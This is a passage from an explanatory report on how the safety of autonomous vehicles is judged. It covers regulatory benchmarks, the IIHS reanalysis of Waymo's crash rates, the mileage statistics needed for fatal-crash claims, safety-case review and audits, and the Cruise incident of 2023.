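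*Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reports a broader check, comparing a driver model with human behaviour in three scenarios. The human data came from published brake response times, recordings from the United States and Africa, and a British driving-simulator experiment. The researchers had tuned the model by hand to match two of the scenarios, so agreement in those two is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

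### What the rules use now

Regulators have changed the benchmark once. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, a list of drafting documents, shows that European Commission researchers presented the Fuzzy Safety Model to the working group in June 2021. The 2023 text includes the model but keeps the reaction-time driver. The criticisms by Olleja and colleagues and by de Gelder and Op den Camp came later.

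In June 2026 the UN adopted rules for fully driverless vehicles, as reported in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new UN Regulation 185, which sits alongside the much narrower Regulation 157, covers cars, buses and lorries. According to UN News (2026), a vehicle must still match or exceed a competent human driver. But *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft global rules, notes that they set no single performance measure. They rely on a safety case, a structured argument from the manufacturer that the vehicle is safe enough.

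Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers show that they meet the human standard by using a reference driver, an assessment of driving behaviour or both. Manufacturers would have to explain their choice, and no approach would be presumed better than the others.

EU law also uses more than one standard. Lane-keeping systems must comply with Regulation 157. The EU adopted separate rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Wang and colleagues say these rules set a target for accidents per hour of driving. The text of the rules also calls for manufacturers to provide documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk.

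Letting manufacturers choose the benchmark avoids writing a poor driver model into law, but it could make outside review harder. Olleja and colleagues could test the drivers in Regulation 157 because the formulas are public. If a manufacturer builds its own reference driver and keeps it confidential, outsiders will not be able to tell whether that driver is competent or careful.

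## Outside reanalysis of robotaxi crash records

Reference drivers are used to test how a car behaves in chosen scenarios. Testing the claim that a company's fleet crashes less often than human drivers do requires counts of real crashes and miles. Waymo publishes both. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, calculated its own crash rate from Waymo's mileage and federal crash reports.

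### How to build a crash rate

A crash-rate claim needs crash and mileage totals for both the AVs and human drivers in similar places. These totals are hard to compare because the AV and human data rarely cover the same things.

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving their AVs. Until June 2025, the order covered almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, but drivers in the United States fail to report about half of all crashes and a third of those that cause injury.

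Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, and Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first would make robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

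Location can change the result as much. Suppose human drivers crash 6 times per million miles downtown and 2 times in the suburbs, and do 20 per cent of their driving downtown. Their overall rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If the fleet crashes once per million miles, its rate is 64 per cent lower than the overall human rate and 79 per cent lower than the adjusted one. Waymo adjusts for location by dividing each city into small map cells and weighting the human rate in each cell by its own mileage there.

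Waymo's downloadable files list its miles in each city, the federal report number of each crash, and the miles and human-driver crashes in each map cell. Release notes from Waymo (2025) explain the files and link to earlier versions. An outsider can trace a crash in Waymo's totals back to the federal report and judge whether Waymo classified it correctly. The miles are harder to check because only Waymo records them.

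### The IIHS study

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes, along with two that had no usable description, which left 736.

Three researchers read the company's description of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous company name. They treated "maybe" as "yes". They always counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, and usually excluded one in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. Two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

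Only 159 crashes, or 22 per cent, passed this test. Waymo cars with no human driver accounted for 64 of them, over about 50 million miles. For comparison, the researchers took police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, and left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{64 / 49.96}{901{,}525 / 221{,}992} = \frac{1.28}{4.06} \approx 0.32$$

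with miles in millions. Waymo's rate was therefore 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 60 to 75 per cent. The results varied by city:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
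| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin result is very weak evidence because it rests on only two crashes in 555,000 miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 per cent below the human rate instead of 3 per cent above it. The data are consistent with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there than its human benchmark.

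The smaller difference in San Francisco is more puzzling. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that it might reflect inconsistent police reporting, and the study's figures support this. More than half of the human crashes recorded in the San Francisco area involved an injury, compared with 29 per cent in Phoenix, so police there probably record fewer minor crashes. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81 per cent lower in Phoenix. The San Francisco urban area also includes Oakland and other places where Waymo did not operate.

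Pooling the cities did not distort the overall figure, even though Waymo and human drivers divide their miles among the cities differently. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city gives a reduction of 67 per cent, and weighting them by city and year gives 69 per cent.

### How much depends on judgment

The decision about which crashes to count matters far more. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the final sample. If the researchers had counted all of them, Waymo's rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent higher than the human rate. A critic who divides the same raw federal reports by miles driven can therefore reach the opposite conclusion.

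Waymo's crash rate would have matched the human rate if about 203 of its crashes had been countable. For that to be true, Teoh and colleagues must have wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 incidents they rejected, or 45 per cent. An error that large is unlikely, but smaller ones are plausible. Across all companies, police were involved in about 92 of the crashes they judged not worth reporting, or 16 per cent. That is slightly more than the number with police involvement among the crashes they counted. They regard their method as conservative, but these figures make that less certain. However, police can attend a crash without filing a report, and counting every crash with police involvement would raise the total by only about 13 per cent.

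IIHS paid for the study. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for this kind of research with several Waymo employees. That gives them a tie to the company, though the checklist also makes it easier to spot a study's shortcuts. More importantly, the study relies on Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have to have overstated them more than threefold to erase the difference in crash rates.

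### Waymo's latest figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It publishes the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals follow:

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
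| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The top row is based on only three crashes. Allowing for chance, they are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent, which is large even at the low end.

The human benchmark for injuries includes a correction for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers do not report. Without it, the reduction falls from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS found 1.27. The correction explains some of this gap, and most of the rest probably arises because Waymo concentrates its driving on the city's busiest streets. The size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on the benchmark, but its injury crash rate is lower even in a deliberately harsh comparison. Waymo's own count across all its cities is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 55 per cent below the uncorrected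 IIHS human rate of about 1.5.

Waymo stated on its blog in September 2026 that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. The number is an estimate of injury crashes avoided. It assumes that each crash would have injured at least one person and that human drivers would otherwise have driven the same 271 million miles.

Waymo's researchers wrote most of the peer-reviewed papers behind these figures. One is Kusano (2023), *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*, which Teoh and colleagues cite for a 55 per cent reduction in police-reported crashes. Another, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. Gizmodo, following a Bloomberg report, objected that much of the evidence for robotaxi safety comes from Waymo itself. Peer reviewers can check a method but do not usually collect the data again, so the IIHS study is valuable even though it covers far fewer miles.

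Journalists also check individual crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* reports that the same reviewers have occasionally found errors in Waymo's reports. Timothy Lee of Understanding AI said there was "nothing obvious" that Waymo should add to its crash statistics.

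### The critics' case

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote the 2019 study of RSS and braking, is the most persistent critic of these comparisons. In a comment on his newsletter, he called Waymo's claims "overstated" and said they would not apply to other companies even if true. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), an American consumer group, lists the main objections in its notes to a podcast episode with him.

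One problem with relying on past crash records is that the software keeps changing. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, argues that any update, new equipment or expansion can make past data a poor guide to the future. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017. Waymo replies that researchers also pool different versions when they study technologies such as automatic emergency braking, and that it assesses each release separately before deployment. Several years of changes have not removed Waymo's advantage in the crash record. In the IIHS data, its rate was 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 and 1.18 in 2024.

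Reanalyzing past crash records cannot show that the next update is safe. In mid-2026 Waymo was driving around 2.7 million miles a week, which at its past rates means about two injury crashes a week and one serious crash every eight months. If an update doubled the injury crash rate, Waymo would probably notice within a month or two, but a doubling of serious crashes could go unnoticed for years at that mileage.

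Remote helpers also make it harder to judge the software from crash records. Waymo's cars can request information from a person in confusing situations, and Waymo says an independent audit found that the programme follows industry best practice. A passenger has no reason to care whether the car or a helper prevented a crash, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to know how good the software is alone, or what would happen if a large fleet ran short of helpers. The federal data don't separate the software's contribution from the helpers'. They list Waymo's driverless cars as having no operator and Cruise's as having a remote one, although both used remote staff, and they do not distinguish giving advice from steering the car.

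Empty cars lower Waymo's injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt, but this effect is too small to explain Waymo's lower injury rate. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, and 81 per cent of their crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent for occupied cars. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as the occupied cars' crashes, and every crash of unknown severity had caused an injury, Waymo's injury rate would still have been about 61 per cent below the human rate. Waymo also points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

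The choice of human drivers also affects the comparison. Average drivers include people who are drunk, tired or driving 20-year-old cars, while Waymo's cars are new. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not make a car "safe". Waymo answers that the average shows what happens when its cars replace ordinary traffic, and that nobody knows how many miles attentive, sober people drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate for drivers like those its NIEON model simulates. Research by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses the problem by comparing Waymo with cars from 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property damage claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles.

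Professional drivers might be a harder benchmark for robotaxis. In the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, Miller describes a report that compared robotaxis with New York's for-hire drivers and concluded that robotaxis could cause more deaths and serious injuries. Miller thinks this conclusion is wrong. Waymo says there is no public data for a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

In its notes, the Center for Auto Safety also criticises baselines from the pandemic years, when driving was unusual. This criticism barely applies to the IIHS study, because 80 per cent of the Waymo miles it covers are from 2024. A bigger weakness is that the researchers could not adjust for speed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes, but nobody publishes how many miles each group drove on such roads.

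Critics also worry that robotaxis endanger others by stopping in the road or braking for no reason. If this were common, other drivers should hit Waymo's cars from behind unusually often. The IIHS study found 13 such two-car crashes, a rate 40 per cent below that of human-driven cars, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. In Waymo's figures, front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of the remaining injury crashes. Neither analysis would include a crash between two other cars swerving around a stopped robotaxi, because Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle.

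More driving could cancel some of the benefit. Waymo miscalculates when it claims that it would have to increase total mileage by over 80 per cent before crashes rose overall. At its reported injury rate, it could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey or a walk replaces no human driving, so every mile adds some risk.

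Koopman's most fundamental objection would apply even if the crash comparison were perfect. He imagines that AVs cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that all 10,000 victims are children hit on school crossings by cars running red lights. Few people would accept this. He therefore wants developers to meet several separate requirements, including no added risk for any vulnerable group. Waymo's data partly address this requirement. They show 7 pedestrian injury crashes, against 93 expected from its benchmark, and 9 cyclist injury crashes, against 65 expected. The IIHS study found a cyclist crash rate 19 per cent above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, too few to confirm or contradict Waymo's figure. Other dangerous behaviour, such as driving past a stopped school bus, may not cause a crash and so may not appear in crash counts.

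### How many miles without a death

Deaths are so rare that crash totals say little about them. Suppose a fleet is no safer than human drivers, who have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. The chance that it drives $n$ miles without one is

$$P(0) = e^{-n/100{,}000{,}000}$$

After 100 million miles, the chance of a clean record is still 37 per cent. It falls to 5 per cent at

$$n = 100{,}000{,}000 \times \ln 20 \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

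A fleet therefore needs about 300 million miles without a death to claim with 95 per cent confidence that it beats the human rate. The requirement is lower if the human rate is higher. About 40,000 deaths in 3.2 trillion miles is 1.25 per 100 million, which reduces the requirement to 240 million miles. On the streets in the IIHS study, 2.2 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so about 136 million miles would be enough. This rate is higher partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.

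None of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study was fatal, but this is almost no evidence about the fleet's rate of fatal crashes. A fleet that had fatal crashes at the human rate would still have a 33 per cent chance of driving 50 million miles without one.

The requirement rises quickly once a fatal crash occurs:

| Fatal crashes | Miles needed to beat one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
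| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A comparison of robotaxi and human crash rates must include robotaxi crashes that were somebody else's fault, because the human rate includes such crashes. Koopman warns in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that "no fatal crashes" in some discussions means only no fatal crashes for which the robotaxi was to blame. Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published results. That category contains about three crashes, so at most about three could have been fatal.

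In The New Republic's *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, Koopman said Waymo would need a billion miles. The Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* gives a similar figure. A billion miles is more than the minimum, but it is a much better test. Even a fleet 80 per cent safer than human drivers would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving 300 million miles without a fatal crash. Over a billion miles, a fleet could have up to four fatal crashes and still beat the human rate. The same fleet would have a 95 per cent chance of doing so, and a fleet only 50 per cent safer than human drivers would have a 44 per cent chance.

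Waymo acknowledges, and its critics largely agree, that it has not driven enough miles to reach a statistically significant result on deaths. The New Republic reports that the company withdrew a claim that it was already reducing them. Waymo argues that its cars avoid common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drink-driving. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but it is a prediction. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes a 2016 study in which RAND warned that demonstrating a reduction in deaths would take hundreds of millions of miles.

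### Tesla's smaller and less open record

Outsiders can learn much less from Tesla's figures. The IIHS study does not cover Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025. According to Electrek, they had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026. DSHR's Blog (2026), a fierce critic of Tesla, noted that Waymo covers that distance in a day and that Tesla, unlike its competitors, withholds the details of incidents it reports to NHTSA.

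Even full disclosure would reveal little yet about whether Tesla's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers. At the human crash rate in the IIHS study, drivers would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes in 380,000 miles, with a 21 per cent chance of having none. Tesla would need about 740,000 miles without such a crash to show that its rate is lower, and more if it had any.

The estimates that make Tesla look bad are also weak. *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) cites an Electrek article that put the Austin robotaxis' crash rate at four times the human rate. AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* counted nine incidents in six months, but could not establish how many miles the cars had driven or how many of those were with a safety driver. Without descriptions of the crashes, nobody can separate the serious ones from scrapes, as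 IIHS researchers did for Waymo. Doing so changed Waymo's result from 83 per cent worse than human drivers to 68 per cent better.

The problem extends beyond Tesla. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company in the federal data published enough mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common measure to inconsistent reporting. IIHS wants NHTSA to require monthly mileage from every company, broken down by location and whether a human was supervising. IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current reporting system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large expansion.

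### What crash records can show about RSS

The IIHS study provides no crash rate for cars that use RSS, and Mobileye does not plan to launch its own American robotaxi service until 2027. Once crash and mileage data for such a fleet are public, outsiders could test its safety as they have tested Waymo's, but the results would not necessarily show whether RSS is sound.

A fleet could have a good record even if the rules were faulty. Suppose RSS allowed cars to pass parked vehicles too fast, and this killed a child once in every 500 million miles. A fleet would have a 58 per cent chance of driving as far as Waymo has without such a crash. The cars might also be safe for reasons other than RSS, such as cautious route planning, low speeds, or software that brakes earlier than the rules require.

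A bad crash record would not prove the rules wrong either, because crash rates also include crashes caused by perception errors, by software that breaks the rules and by other drivers. In the IIHS study, the researchers judged that a Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of 64 crashes.

An individual crash can be more informative than the total, because investigators could check whether the car obeyed RSS and still caused the crash. To do this, they would need the recorded speeds and gaps and the parameter values the car's software was using. The federal reports give the AV's speed before impact and a short, often redacted description.

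## Inspection by auditors and regulators

Crash records leave out most of what a developer knows about its cars, including test results, sensor recordings and the reasons engineers gave for releasing an update. Auditors and regulators can ask to see this material. They often start with the safety case, the developer's structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough.

### How reviewers attack a safety case

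A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as that the car is acceptably safe within its ODD. The developer splits this into narrower claims until each one has a piece of evidence to support it. One industrial safety case used in *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) has 317 parts for adaptive cruise control alone.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines as any factors, conditions or events that weaken or invalidate a safety claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim may be false, and an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound.

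The developer can refute a defeater with new evidence, narrow the claim, or openly accept the remaining doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported until someone has settled whether the defeater is right, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. Mobileye's open invitation puts that burden on the critic, because RSS stands until somebody finds a scenario that defeats it.

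People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. To counter this bias, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a systematic search for defeaters. One method is to write a countercase, a complete argument that the system is not safe.

### Does the car yield to emergency vehicles?

In 2024, Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to review how its cars and staff deal with police, fire and ambulance crews. According to Waymo (2024), TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course tests and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions and handle active accident scenes.

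A reviewer could undermine this evidence by arguing that a closed course is easier than a busy road. The reviewer could also raise an undercutting defeater by arguing that obeying an officer standing at an accident scene does not show that the car can respond correctly to a moving patrol car.

A real failure is more damaging to a safety claim. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that on 6 November 2026 a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them. A video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down. The incident rebuts the claim that the car always yields to emergency vehicles.

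The developer might then claim only that the car yields in at least 99 per cent of encounters. To support this with 95 per cent confidence, it would need an unbroken run of $n$ successful tests, where

$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which means at least 299 tests. A claim of 95 per cent would need 59 tests, and a claim of 99.9 per cent would need almost 3,000. The tests would also have to resemble the encounters that cars have on real roads. Waymo's announcement does not give the number of tests. A reviewer could also ask whether 99 per cent is good enough, because a fleet that met 1,000 emergency vehicles a week would still fail to yield to about ten of them.

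The developer could instead claim that the car yields on surface streets. The failure on Interstate 280 would not contradict this claim, but the car would then have to stay off freeways. Manheim's list of exceptions on LessWrong, by contrast, narrowed the claim without changing where the car drives.

Gohar and colleagues propose recording each defeater on a card with six headings. A card for the traffic break might look like this:

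| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| What | The car tried to pass a police traffic break. Another driver filmed it. |
| Who | The reviewer who raised the problem, with their expertise |
| When | 6 November 2026, with the software version the car was running |
| Where | Freeways, when moving police vehicles are holding back traffic |
| Why it matters | An officer had to swerve in front of the car, and the published tests mention only officers' instructions and accident scenes. |
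| How to resolve it | Keep the car off freeways, test it with moving patrol cars, and record any remaining risk. |

Gohar and colleagues also want developers to keep a record of rejected challenges and the replies to them, and warn that poor records make audits easier to game. They have so far tried the cards on only two example systems, so it isn't clear how much the cards would help working auditors.

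Language models can now generate large numbers of defeaters, which are reasons a safety argument might fail. In *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the model DeepSeek-R1 reviewed a safety case for Baidu's Apollo and generated the objection that the same test logs were cited for a claim about design and a claim about operation, and might not cover both. The objection is sensible, but only someone with access to the logs can check whether it is correct.

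### What UL 4600 asks of an assessor

UL 4600 is an American standard for AV safety cases, published in April 2020 by Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body. Koopman was its lead technical contributor. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes it as a 281-page list of things to consider, from lightning striking a moving vehicle to spotting pieces of black tyre tread on newly laid black tarmac.

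According to UL, the standard does not set acceptable levels of risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that whoever writes a safety case has to define what "safe" means. Two developers could therefore both comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide that a principal contributor last updated in 2021, experts within the development team assess the technical content, while an independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and whether a reader can trace each claim to its evidence. This assessor might approve a safety case that used the original RSS formula with unsuitable braking limits, provided the paperwork was complete.

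The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. The assessor's report covers how far the developer has met the standard, but not what the safety case contains. The developer does not have to publish the report or the safety case, and receives no special certificate. Koopman told Mobility Engineering that only "the people in the room" know when an assessor approves a safety case.

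### When the developer pays the assessor

An outside assessor is separate from the developer's management, but the developer usually chooses the firm, agrees with it on what to examine and pays it. A harsh assessor may lose future work. But a certification company also has a reputation to protect, and it can see confidential material that other outside critics cannot.

Froome's *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* describes confusion in British practice over whether independent reviewers audit, assess or advise. Broadly, auditors check whether a developer followed its procedures, while assessors judge whether the safety argument is convincing. Advisers help to improve the argument, so an adviser who later assesses the same safety case is judging their own work.

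Using a separate company does not guarantee careful review. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) gives the example of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed and that the independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, had endorsed it without properly checking the work.

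*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that doubts about reviewers' competence also cast doubt on the defeaters they identify. But adding another layer of review for every such doubt could make a safety case needlessly complicated.

The pool of specialists is also small. In 2020 Koopman was chief technology officer of Edge Case Research. In 2024 the self-driving truck company Gatik hired Edge Case Research and TÜV SÜD to assess its safety case. Gatik's *Moving at the Speed of Safety* lists compliance with UL 4600 as part of the assessment. TÜV SÜD has also reviewed Waymo and Mobileye, so a blind spot at one assessor could affect several developers.

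### Waymo's audits

TÜV SÜD has completed three reviews for Waymo. Most of the benchmarks came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

| Programme | Announced | What TÜV SÜD examined | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealing with emergency crews | 2024 | Procedures and closed-course tests | AVSC guidance |
| Managing the safety case | 2025 | Written policies and interviews with staff | AVSC guidance and the international standard ISO 15026-2 |
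| Remote assistance | 2025 | Training and working practices, with a site visit lasting several days | AVSC guidance |

In the second review, TÜV SÜD examined how Waymo writes claims, finds evidence and manages the process. Waymo (2025) reports that its programme followed all the relevant guidance. Following guidance makes careless mistakes less likely, but it does not show that the safety case's conclusion is correct. Waymo does not report that TÜV SÜD searched for defeaters or repeated any of the tests behind the claims.

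Waymo also helped shape the benchmarks. Francesca Favarò, its head of safety best practices, said in the 2024 announcement that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". An industry benchmark is weaker evidence when the company under review influenced it, though the benchmark can still be demanding.

Waymo announced the results in blog posts that do not list any faults or describe any changes TÜV SÜD requested, so outsiders know that Waymo passed but not by how much.

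### Audits of Gatik and Mobileye

Gatik promised in 2024 to publish its audit findings, as Tech Brew's *AV companies make the data case for driverless rides* (2024) reported. In its first announcement of results, Gatik (2025) described "independent validation" of its safety case and functional safety work. It later issued a corrected version, saying only that there had been "multiple revisions". In that version, Gatik called the review a "preliminary assessment" of its approach and a "progress checkpoint".

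The two descriptions are very different, because a company can have a good plan for its safety case before it has collected enough evidence to show that its trucks are safe. Gatik's chief executive still referred to an "independently-validated audit" in a quotation displayed beside the corrected text.

TÜV SÜD spent a year reviewing Mobileye's safety management system, meaning its policies, processes and division of responsibility for safety. Mobileye (2026) uses "certifies" in its headline, but the article describes a formal recommendation under EU rules, issued in March 2026. The article does not mention RSS, so the review is evidence about how Mobileye manages safety, not about whether the RSS rules are sound or whether Mobileye's cars follow them.

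Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published its safety framework in 2026. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework is the company's own method, not an independent certification, but that regulators and academics can now examine it. Zoox said that 3 million miles of driving had made it highly confident in its safety predictions. That distance could reveal a high rate of ordinary crashes, but it is far too short to show that fatal crashes are rare.

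### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The case of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows the risk of a regulator depending on a developer's own account. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

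Cruise staff met officials from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video the staff showed ended when the car first stopped, and they did not disclose that it had moved again. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the complete video, which it received on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits, on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting.

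Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 200,000 documents and interviewed 88 people. In their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, they found that Cruise staff had intended to play the full video and rely on it to show officials what happened. Internet problems had probably kept officials in some meetings from seeing it clearly, and nobody from Cruise described the dragging aloud, though more than 100 employees already knew about it.

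The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found that the car pulled over instead of staying where it was because it had misclassified the collision as a side impact.

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December. According to a California Assembly document, Cruise lost its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

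The DMV could correct Cruise's first account because another agency had more complete information. If Cruise had been the only source, officials might have treated the crash as one that a human driver caused and the Cruise car could not avoid. A crash count would not have revealed the dragging either, since it would include one injury crash in both cases.

The law firm's report is also worth comparing with the TÜV SÜD audits. Cruise paid for the investigation, yet the report was highly critical. This was probably because the lawyers had access to internal messages and Cruise was under pressure to publish the findings. A reviewer paid by the developer can therefore produce valuable evidence, but outsiders need to see the findings.

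### Legal powers to demand evidence

The law gives regulators very different powers, depending on where a car drives.

| Rules | What reviewers can demand or check | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 | A safety case, an audit of safety management, and tests | Adopted in June 2026 but not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Design documents, an audit of safety management, track and road tests, and evidence that simulations are credible | In force since 2022 |
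| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Safety information before authorisation and during use | Passed in May 2024; the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
| California's rules | A safety case, minimum test mileage, and data on mileage and failures | New rules adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in |
| US federal rules | Crash reports, and records needed for a defect investigation | Mainly self-certification by manufacturers |

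Under the UN and EU systems, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The manufacturer may pay a testing company to do much of the work, but the authority decides which companies are qualified and whether to approve the vehicle type. This makes the testing company more independent than it would be in a voluntary audit.

Britain's law addresses the main problem in the Cruise case by making it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold relevant information, with heavier penalties if this leads to death or serious injury. It also provides for government inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame. These powers will matter most once the full system is running.

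California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a process in which manufacturers test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply for commercial deployment. Cars and other light vehicles must cover 50,000 miles in each phase. Vehicles that crashed at the human rate in the IIHS study would have an 82 per cent chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash, so a clean test record is very weak evidence of safety. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the safety case.

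A second state agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), decides whether a robotaxi company may charge fares. Its staff approved one Waymo filing on 14 August, more than six months after the company submitted it (CPUC, 2026).

US manufacturers generally certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA can investigate defects and order recalls, but it does not normally approve vehicles in advance. Zoox needed an exemption because its robotaxi lacks the controls a human driver would use.

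NHTSA also encourages companies to file voluntary safety self-assessments. Its *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index lists documents from 26 companies. These include Apple, which gave up its car project in 2024, but not Tesla or Mobileye. NHTSA states that a listing is not an endorsement. Axios' *How safe is safe enough?* (2025) found that the filings vary in rigour and some resemble marketing brochures. According to UL Standards & Engagement, the proposed BUILD America 250 Act would require safety cases for automated trucks that cross state lines.

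### California's freeway restriction

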